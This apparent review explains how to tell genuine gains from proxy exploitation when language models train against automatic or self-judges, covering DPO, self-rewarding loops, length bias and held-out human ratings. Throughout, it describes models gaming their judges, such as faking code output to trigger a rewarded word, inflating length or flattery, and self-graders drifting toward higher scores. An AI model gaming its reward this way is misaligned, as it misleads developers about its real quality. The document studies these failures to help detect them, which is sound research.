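# Telling real improvement from proxy exploitation during iterative self-training

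## What does it mean for a model to exploit its own judge?

Language models first learn from large amounts of text. In a second stage, called post-training, developers make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. Early post-training relied on people to compare or grade the model's responses. Because people are slow and expensive, developers now often use an automatic judge instead. The model writes responses, the judge scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Iterative self-training repeats these steps, starting each round with the model from the previous one.

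Training pushes up the judge's score, but judges make mistakes. So the score can rise because the responses got better, or because the model drifted toward responses the judge wrongly accepts. Researchers call the second case proxy exploitation, reward hacking or overoptimization. Both cases can produce the same training curve.

### One round of the loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that uses no answer key. A program takes 16 mathematics problems and samples 32 responses to each from the policy. For each problem, it treats the most common final answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to responses with that answer and 0 to the rest. One training step shifts the policy toward the rewarded responses,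 and the program moves on to the next 16 problems.

The judge here is a vote among the policy's own samples, so the score is a consensus reward. In other designs, the judge can be the policy itself, prompted to give a grade, as in self-rewarding language models. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about sound, a copy of the policy compares reasoning paths in pairs, and the total reward also includes a separate reward for the accuracy of the final answer. The judge can also be another language model that stays frozen throughout training, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

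A frozen judge has the same flaws in every round, although the policy may not encounter them until later rounds. When the policy grades itself, every update changes the grader too. It can still grade well. *DRACO* (2026) re-sent the judging requests from a training run to the policy's own previous checkpoint, which applied a rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4, the usual outside judge, but did less well at the judge's two other jobs.

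The concern is mostly which mistakes a self-judge makes. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both edit and grade college application essays. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the grades rose and stayed high, but human ratings had fallen by the last revision. Repeated editing caused this without any change to the model's weights. They hypothesize that the author and judge rely on the same shortcuts, so an edit that looks like an improvement to one also does to the other.

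Policy-gradient training uses the scores directly to update the model. It computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, and adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely. If 24 of 32 responses match the majority answer, the average reward is 0.75, so each match has an advantage of 0.25 and each miss has an advantage of −0.75.

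Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, works from pairs. The judge picks the better of two responses, and training raises the probability of the winner $y_w$ relative to the loser $y_l$, with both measured against a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training. Let $s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how far training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$. For each pair, DPO minimizes

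$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

$\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

DPO and the usual forms of policy-gradient training aim at the same target: high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence:

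$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference model is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the natural log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Its unit is the nat. Zero means the two distributions are identical, and 1 nat means the policy's responses are, on (geometric) average, about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

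### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the proxy reward, the thing that training maximizes. On the right, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the gold reward, the quality that developers really want. The bias $B$ covers whatever the judge systematically overpays for, such as length, flattery or particular words, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Exploitation then has an exact meaning. Over training time $t$,

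$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0$$

The average bias rises while the average quality stays flat or falls.

The formula separates bias from noise because the policy can learn to produce bias but not noise. If a judge randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The signal is weaker than a perfect judge's, but it still favors right answers. (These errors are not exactly the formula's $\varepsilon$, since they bring the average scores of right and wrong answers closer together. But as with $\varepsilon$, the policy can't trigger them through its choice of wording.) Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty judges and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can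 learn to trigger may stop or reverse it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest demonstration in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a judge that also accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report a resulting accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% under a correct judge. When the accepted word was "Certainly", which can precede a correct solution, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

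The following four invented runs start from the same model. Scores are on a ten-point scale, averaged over enough responses to make noise negligible.

| | Quality | Bias | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Run A: real improvement | 6.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Run B: exploitation | 4.8 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Run C: mixture | 5.7 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Run D: stalling | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

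A developer who can see only the last column cannot tell A, B and C apart. Run A is a success, and run B has made the model slightly worse. Run C falls outside the strict definition of exploitation because quality is still going up, but less than half of its score gain is real, so the score shows about twice the actual improvement.

Run D is harder to interpret than it looks, because a flat score can also hide a loss of quality that is offset by a growing bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from post-training, reports on an agent whose training reward stayed near 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

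Wang and colleagues made a judge's bias visible by adding it themselves. They added 0.5 to an ordinary language-model judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, and logged the original score and the bonus separately. The model they trained, Qwen3-4B, started at 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. Training without the bonus raised its score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised the score only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for praising its own answer lowered it to 36.1.

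Those look like real improvement, a mixture and exploitation, but the labels depend on which stretch of training one looks at. In the word-bonus run, the clean part of the score stopped improving at some point while the total kept climbing, so the run is a mixture overall and exploitation in its later part. Two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset showed no exploitation, apparently because the policy so rarely produced the rewarded feature. The "clean" score also came from a language model whose own biases nobody measured, so even this experiment has only a stand-in for true quality.

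### Why the training record is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, even a cleverer reading of the training data can't separate run A from run B. The proof considers a fixed judge that accepts or rejects each response and a monitor with access to everything the loop produces, including prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients. Training never uses the true correctness of a response, so it runs identically and leaves the same records whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. Any monitor that raises the alarm when some are wrong must therefore raise it just as often when all are correct.

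This is a worst-case result because it assumes that the monitor has no information about which errors are plausible. A developer may know, for example, that judges tend to favor long answers, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record.

Testing the judge before training doesn't show whether the model will exploit it, either. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) explain why with a toy model in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. For example, suppose 99% of the starting policy's responses are good, with a quality of 0 and a judge's score of 0. The other 1% are bad, with a quality of −1, but the judge gives them +1. The judge's average error on samples from this policy is only 0.02, which would pass most inspections.

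Training to the optimum with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the bad responses become about 148 times more likely relative to the good ones and now make up 60% of the output. The judge's average score rises from 0.01 to 0.60, while true quality falls from −0.01 to −0.60, at a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats. The judge has not changed, but the policy now produces more of the responses that the judge scores incorrectly.

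### Why such loops work at all

Given all this, it may seem odd that a model could learn anything from its own verdicts. The usual explanation is that judging can be easier than producing. Checking a filled-in sudoku takes less work than solving one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a quantity, the generation–verification gap. For a policy $f$ and a judge $g$,

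$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = Q(f_g) - Q(f)$$

where $Q$ is average true quality and $f_g$ is the policy's output after the judge has filtered or reweighted it. If 40% of all responses are correct, and 55% of those that the judge keeps, the gap is 15 points. A training step that copies the filtered output faithfully should gain about that much.

The gap varies widely by task and model. On 4-by-4 sudokus, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering by its own judgment added 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models had no useful gap, presumably because they couldn't reliably check a sudoku either. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps under one point at every size, and they suggest this is because a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

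Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate that explanation. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves. This gap usually closed with more training. So facts can have a gap too, but perhaps only temporarily, when the model has seen a fact a few times but not often enough. They also found that self-judging was flawed, because models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

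Gaps also shrink over repeated rounds. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on grade-school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. This stalling is more harmful than it sounds, because a judge with no gap can still score some answers higher than others. Filtering by those scores raises the average score without changing quality, so any further rise is bias, apart from side effects of training.

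### Looking from outside the loop

The direct remedy is a held-out check: a measure of quality that the loop never trains on and the judge never sees. Take $m$ prompts that are not in the training set, sample a response to each, and have people or an answer key grade them with a function $g$:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i, y_i)$$

If the judge scores the same responses on the same scale, its average score minus $\hat{Q}$ estimates the bias, which is the column missing from the table of runs. The quality of $g$ and of the sample limits how accurate this estimate can be. With 500 prompts and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a slow decline can go unnoticed for several rounds.

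A held-out score can also rise because a model has started giving answers in the format the test requires. Two of the Qwen-1.5 models gained more in their first round than their gap could account for, and Song and colleagues traced the excess to this change in format.

Held-out human ratings are the most direct version of this check, and stronger AI judges and hidden tests are cheaper substitutes. Developers can also monitor quantities the loop already produces: how often the judge and policy agree, how far the policy has moved in KL divergence, how varied its responses are, and its logs or internal activations. The proof by Moya and colleagues applies to anything computed from the training record alone, so these signals are at best circumstantial evidence, useful where experience has linked them to exploitation. Every candidate signal should be checked for whether it changes when exploitation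 starts and whether it stays steady when the model is really improving.

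## How much of the gain in iterative preference optimization was real?

The best-known test of a self-judging loop is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote responses, graded them itself and learned from the grades by DPO. Its win rate on a popular benchmark doubled, but its responses also became more than twice as long, and the benchmark's grader was another language model with a known bias toward long answers. Later experiments suggest that much of the gain from such loops remains after correcting for length, but they don't establish what else the grader was rewarding.

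### Two rounds on Llama 2

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading to produce a model they call M1. For each new prompt, M1 wrote four responses and graded each one three times on a five-point scale, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a DPO pair. Training M1 on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 graded its own responses to make another 6,942 pairs, and training on those produced M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but only two used self-judged pairs.

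In the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Mean length (characters) | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Grade-school math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
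| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% | 31.9% |

The agreement column is the evidence that the model also became a better judge. It shows how often the model ranked two human-written responses in the same order as human raters did. Most of this ability came from the grading examples, since a model trained without them agreed with the raters only 65.1% of the time. But the two self-judging rounds added three points with no new grading examples, perhaps because grading is itself a form of instruction following.

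However, this test used a fixed set of responses written by people, while in the loop the model graded its own responses, which changed each round. A judge can improve on the fixed set and still make worse mistakes on the responses that training now favors, as in the toy model by Dandapanthula and colleagues.

Scores on four of the five standard benchmarks in Yuan and colleagues' main comparison fell in both self-judging rounds, by 1.7 to 4.4 points in total, and the fifth stayed flat. They describe the scores as roughly maintained, and the training prompts had little to do with math or trivia. Still, any gains appeared only in open-ended conversation, where there is no answer key.

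Yuan and colleagues did look for outside confirmation. Some of them compared each model with a baseline in a blind test on 50 prompts, and the later models won by larger margins. But with 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 percentage points, and people also tend to prefer longer responses. Training also relied on some outside judgment, since Claude 2, another company's model, compared checkpoints to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues left open both the role of length and whether reward hacking had occurred. If GPT-4 and the self-judge both overrate longer responses, both scores will rise with length whether or not the responses improve.

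### Taking length out

*RainbowPO* (2024) describes the correction for response length that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced. A logistic regression predicts the grader's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for responses of equal length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

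Two later experiments report both kinds of win rate. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) ran plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used Llama 3 8B and added a rule against length when choosing pairs. The winner was the shortest response with a score near the top, and the loser was the longest with a score near the bottom. The table compares each run's fine-tuned starting model with the model from its fourth self-judging round.

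| Run | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, no length rule | 1,324 → 1,882 | 6.0% → 19.7% | 8.7% → 19.9% |
| Self-rewarding with length rule | 1,943 → 2,005 | 25.1% → 35.4% | 25.5% → 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding with length rule | 1,943 → 2,003 | 25.1% → 39.5% | 25.5% → 39.4% |

In the first run, the gain was 13.7 points before correcting for length and 11.2 after, so about four fifths of it remained. In the second, the win rate rose by ten points even though length barely changed. Length alone therefore can't explain the gains. It probably explains more of the original 70B result, where responses grew by 134%, compared with 42% in the first run here.

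The length correction has limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the length requested in one model's prompts, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That range is larger than the gain from most single rounds of self-rewarding training. The regression removes only the effect of length, and the grader, GPT-4, is itself a language model. If the responses also became more flattering or more confident, the corrected win rate still includes any extra wins GPT-4 gave them for that.

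Meta-rewarding gets its extra four points by training the judge as well. The same model compares two of its own written judgments, picks the better one, and learns from these pairs by DPO. When the researchers had each round's judge grade responses from the original, untrained model, the mean grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. That model had not changed, so the whole rise came from the judge. The cause was a growing bias toward higher grades in the comparisons between judgments. The judgment with the higher grade won 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second.

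When the judge is also being trained, the scores it gives can rise even if the policy hasn't improved. Researchers can check for this by regrading a fixed set of old responses with each new judge and treating any change in the scores as drift in the judge. They can also compare the judge's rankings with human ones. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's agreement with humans rose at first and then fell in later rounds.

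### New labels every round

Unlike a self-rewarding loop, iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets new information about what people want. In each round, people compare responses from the current policy, and developers train a new reward model on these comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much this helps, using a simulation small enough to repeat many times.

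Wolf and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters and provided the gold reward. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. The experiment ran for four rounds with eight random seeds (four seeds for one of the configurations).

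In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. In the best designs, it stayed positive at the same distance in later rounds, and the gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round.

This happens because the labeled responses come from a different policy each round. The first proxy is trained only on responses from the starting policy, so its scores for the unusual responses a trained policy produces are guesses, and the policy learns to exploit them. In the next round, the gold model labels responses from the trained policy, including the exploits, and the new proxy learns to score those low. In the toy model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, labels collected after training would mostly be for the responses the judge had scored wrongly.

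Results depended a lot on how the rounds were connected, and training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Part of the benefit might come from continuing to train against old exploits, which a policy could otherwise rediscover. But most of it seems to come from having more data, because one round's worth of comparisons sampled from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, although methods that combined reward models came closer to matching the results of pooling the data when each proxy had 160 million parameters.

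The other choice was which weights the policy should start from in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable because exploits learned in one round didn't carry over to the next, though the policy also had to relearn what it had got right. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover. Their responses had become less varied, which gave training a narrower range of responses to select from, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

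Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design, and improvements had largely levelled off after three. Averages also understated the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic that is zero when the two match. In every round, the mismatch grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point, even where the average scores were close. Training reinforces the highest-scoring responses, so disagreement about those responses does more damage than an average suggests.

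The original self-rewarding loop lacks both protections, since each round continues from the last model and adds no outside labels. Its two short rounds of DPO optimize against the judge far less than the simulation's thousands of steps with a weak penalty, so the simulation's collapse doesn't predict that this loop would collapse too. The simulation does suggest that running more rounds won't fix an exploit if the judge is never trained to detect it.

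### When the signal runs out

A self-rewarding loop can also run out of training signal. DPO relies on a difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and that difference shrinks as the model gets more consistent. In Wang and colleagues' run on Llama 3.1 8B, an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, scored both responses in each round, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

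The DPO gradient shows why this matters. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r = \beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]$ is the margin from the DPO loss. The factor in round brackets lies between 0 and 1. The factor in square brackets is a push toward the winner minus a push toward the loser, and if the two responses are nearly the same, the pushes cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this difference is at most $C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations behind the two responses. As long as $C$ stays bounded, the update goes to zero when the representations converge.

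The resulting plateau is neither improvement nor exploitation. In the experiment, the loop slowed but did not stop, with length-controlled win rates of 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over the four rounds. Scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly in the last round, and on the one with published error bars, noise could explain the drop. A shrinking score gap is a useful warning of a stall, but it can also occur because the grader already gives scores near the top of a five-point scale, a problem that *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports. The similarity of the representations is a helpful second check.

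To fix this, Wang and colleagues took losing responses from the original model when those scored lower, and winning responses from a temporary, further-trained model when those scored higher. This raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.9%. It also brings back a risk, because any feature that distinguishes new responses from old ones now also distinguishes winners from losers. Mean length rose to 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 for plain self-rewarding.

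DPO has a related weakness because its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses and barely changes when something affects both. *ECHO* (2026) traces a breakdown in text generation to a shift in the model's final internal state that is common to chosen and rejected responses. The models could still rank held-out pairs correctly while the quality of their own writing collapsed. Across runs, ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with an external judge's scores, so runs that ranked pairs more accurately tended to score worse. The breakdown didn't require exploiting a flawed reward, and the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that the dynamics of optimization alone can make a self-trained model worse.

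Loops outside preference training show the same diminishing returns. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a system called ECG-RSI, which cut its error rate from 39.6% to 21.3% in three rounds on the data it used for feedback. Its successive gains on seven external benchmarks were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points. In another system, R²Flow, most of the changes the loop accepted based on its reward raised that reward but lowered the held-out score.

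### Length as a symptom

Researchers watch length more than any other surface feature, partly because it is easy to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) grouped responses by length and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each group. The gains within groups were much smaller than the overall gain, so most of the improvement came from moving to longer responses. One exception was a set of technical questions where responses were already close to the maximum length.

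Judges don't always favor length, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, with one of the two padded. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was longer and 50% when it was shorter. A newer model, from AllenAI, did better when the correct solution was shorter (81%) than when it was longer (56%). Removing the length signal from DeBERTa's scores left it near chance in both cases, which suggests that length accounted for most of its apparent skill.

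A judge that favors brevity can do as much harm as one that favors length. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used a language model to judge short Chinese essays for natural style, then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the judge's choices with DPO. The judge picked the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its verdict was consistent. After training on 240 pairs, the median essay length fell from 237 characters to 75, though the prompts asked for about 300. The outputs violated a length limit set in advance, which exposed the problem before any blind comparison.

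Qian then tried pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 30 characters. The essays still came out short, because the conversational style that the judge favored tends to be brief. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen essays helped. A strong version of this term erased the gains in style, while a weaker one kept them and restored part of the length. The experiment used one small model and eight held-out prompts, so it demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how common it is.

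A length check should therefore flag both increases and decreases in length. It will give false alarms when a task calls for longer or shorter answers, and it misses the many kinds of exploitation that don't change length. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes evidence that raters and reward models also favor lists, bold text, links, emojis and agreement with the user.

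These features are correlated, so suppressing one can push a model toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using Llama 3.2 3B and a well-regarded reward model. They subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward, testing three penalty strengths, including zero, with four seeds each. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

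One likely explanation is that a length penalty discourages expressing doubt, because doing so takes extra words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. This experiment also doesn't rule out that shorter responses leave less room to recall or work out the answer.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't reveal how training will turn out. They construct four cases with identical test responses, reward models and true quality scores, so every possible score on the test set is the same in all four. Only the starting policy differs. After training, one case is a clean success, one improves but picks up a new bias, one swaps the old bias for a new one with no gain in quality, and one overcorrects and gets worse. To tell the cases apart, developers have to measure the quality of the trained policy's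 responses and the features that the correction did not target.

Published corrections have failed in this way. Lamparth and colleagues found that one correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled responses to all prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, all four state-of-the-art reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. The same doubt applies to the length-controlled gains from self-rewarding, where a bias involving confidence or tone could have replaced the length bias.

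### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic account. They show that one round of self-rewarding can fail badly if the starting model spreads its probability over many responses, and that repeated rounds can overcome this. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound is

$$\Pr\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}$$

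where $A = c^{-1/2}$ and $B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$.

The left side is the share of prompts for which the final model gives its own favorite response, $y_T^*$, a probability of $1-\delta$ or less, so a small value means the model is confident on almost all prompts. The number $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model was by averaging 1 divided by the probability of the favorite response. The term containing it, $B_T$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the rest falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This fits the common pattern of fast early gains followed by a plateau.

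The result assumes that the training can represent the ideal updated model. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the most likely response has a probability of at least $c$ and leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability. For long responses, $c$ is tiny. A 100-token response with a 90% probability at each token has a probability of about 0.00003 overall, so $n$ would have to exceed roughly 38,000 before the bound became informative, even with $\gamma$ and $\delta$ equal to 1. The definitions imply that $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so $B_T$ never exceeds $A$ and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

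The larger limitation is the reward. In Fu and colleagues' model, a response's reward is its own log-probability, whereas Yuan and colleagues had the model write out a grade. With this reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

This makes likely responses more likely without changing how responses rank by probability. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. With $\beta = 1$, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. If that answer is wrong and the alternative is right, accuracy falls from 40% to about 4%, while the average reward rises exactly as it would if the first answer were right.

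## What can held-out human ratings show?

Human ratings are the most direct held-out check on whether a rising judge score reflects real improvement. People rate new responses from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint produced them or how the judge scored them, and developers plot the average human rating alongside the average judge score.

What matters is how the two curves move, not how far apart they are. In *CogEvol* (2026), a project on generating educational web pages, the reward averaged 0.54 on pages that people rated 0.25 on average, both on a scale from 0 to 1. That judge is lenient, but a lenient judge isn't necessarily an exploited one. If it overrates the starting model and the trained model equally, the difference between its two scores is still right. A better measure of divergence is therefore

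$$D_t = \frac{J_t - J_0}{s_J} - \frac{H_t - H_0}{s_H}$$

where $J_t$ and $H_t$ are the average judge and human scores at checkpoint $t$, and $s_J$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations of the scores on the starting model's responses. A constant offset cancels, and the division puts the two scales on the same footing. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, use this measure with automatic scorers in place of people. A $D_t$ that keeps growing is a warning.

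The correlation between judge and human scores within a single checkpoint can also fall. The judge then no longer ranks the policy's responses as people do, even if the average scores still look fine.

Both signs can give false alarms. Noisy human ratings inflate $s_H$, so $D_t$ rises gradually even in a run without proxy exploitation. Raters' standards can also shift between sessions. Including some of the starting model's responses in every batch reveals that shift, just as regrading old responses reveals drift in a judge.

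### An essay editor that graded itself

The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues dates from 2024, but its rating procedure is still worth copying. One model, acting as both author and judge, put 23 essays through five rounds of feedback and revision. The 23 human raters were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities, and all completed a trial round on essays of known quality. Three raters graded each essay, using the same rubric as the model. No rater saw two versions of the same essay, so none could reward a draft just for looking more polished than the previous one.

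GPT-3.5's grades were close to the human ones on the original essays and diverged only during the revisions. Human scores kept rising along with the model's only for grammar and punctuation. For the other parts of the rubric, human scores either stopped rising after one revision or fell.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback. Those grades stayed close to the human ratings, so the model could judge the essays, and something about the ongoing exchange made its grades less accurate. The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role was given three rounds and the other was given one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this, because the mismatched pairs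 were given more text in total than the pair with one round each, which did diverge. But each average score covers only 23 essays, so the comparison could have missed a moderate gap.

When GPT-4 filled both roles, the grades were still inflated, but human ratings also rose toward the end, which looks more like leniency than exploitation. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to exploitation, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

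### Human ratings in newer loops

Chen and Pan went further by training the model's weights. Their image generator scored how well its own images matched the prompt, and its self-score rose while outside scores fell. In one version the judge was frozen, and in the other it shared weights with the generator and so changed during training. Three raters compared images from before and after training for 100 prompts. Excluding ties, they rated the image from before training more faithful to the prompt 68% of the time with the frozen judge and 74% with the shared one.

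When asked which image was better rendered, the same raters had no clear preference. The trained model's images looked fine but showed the wrong thing, most often a wrong action, pose or spatial relation. Asking only which image was "better" might not have revealed this. The raters saw only images from the start and end of training, so their ratings confirm the exploitation but not when it began.

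People can also catch problems that AI judges overlook. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), one reward closely tracked response length, and by step 60 the policy's responses had reached the 1,024-token maximum. Human and AI rankings of seven models mostly agreed, but people marked down the model trained with that reward for verbosity.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, reports the longest series, covering 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation, with new human preferences collected along the way. Before launch, people preferred each new version to the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward model overestimated the gains, but both measures favored the new versions. Against a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, the human win rate rose from 37.4% for version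 3 to 46.2% for version 7, which is stronger evidence that the small gains accumulated.

Version 12's reward-model win rate jumped to 70.7% on user traffic, above the usual 50–65%, but dropped to 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long test with real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting. User behavior was a reasonable stand-in for the gold reward because their goal was engagement, but it would be a poor one for a model that is supposed to give correct answers.

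### How many comparisons it takes

Steps as small as Meta's are very hard to measure. Suppose people compare $n$ independent pairs of responses, and the new model's true win rate is $p$. To tell $p$ from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, developers need

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

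| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

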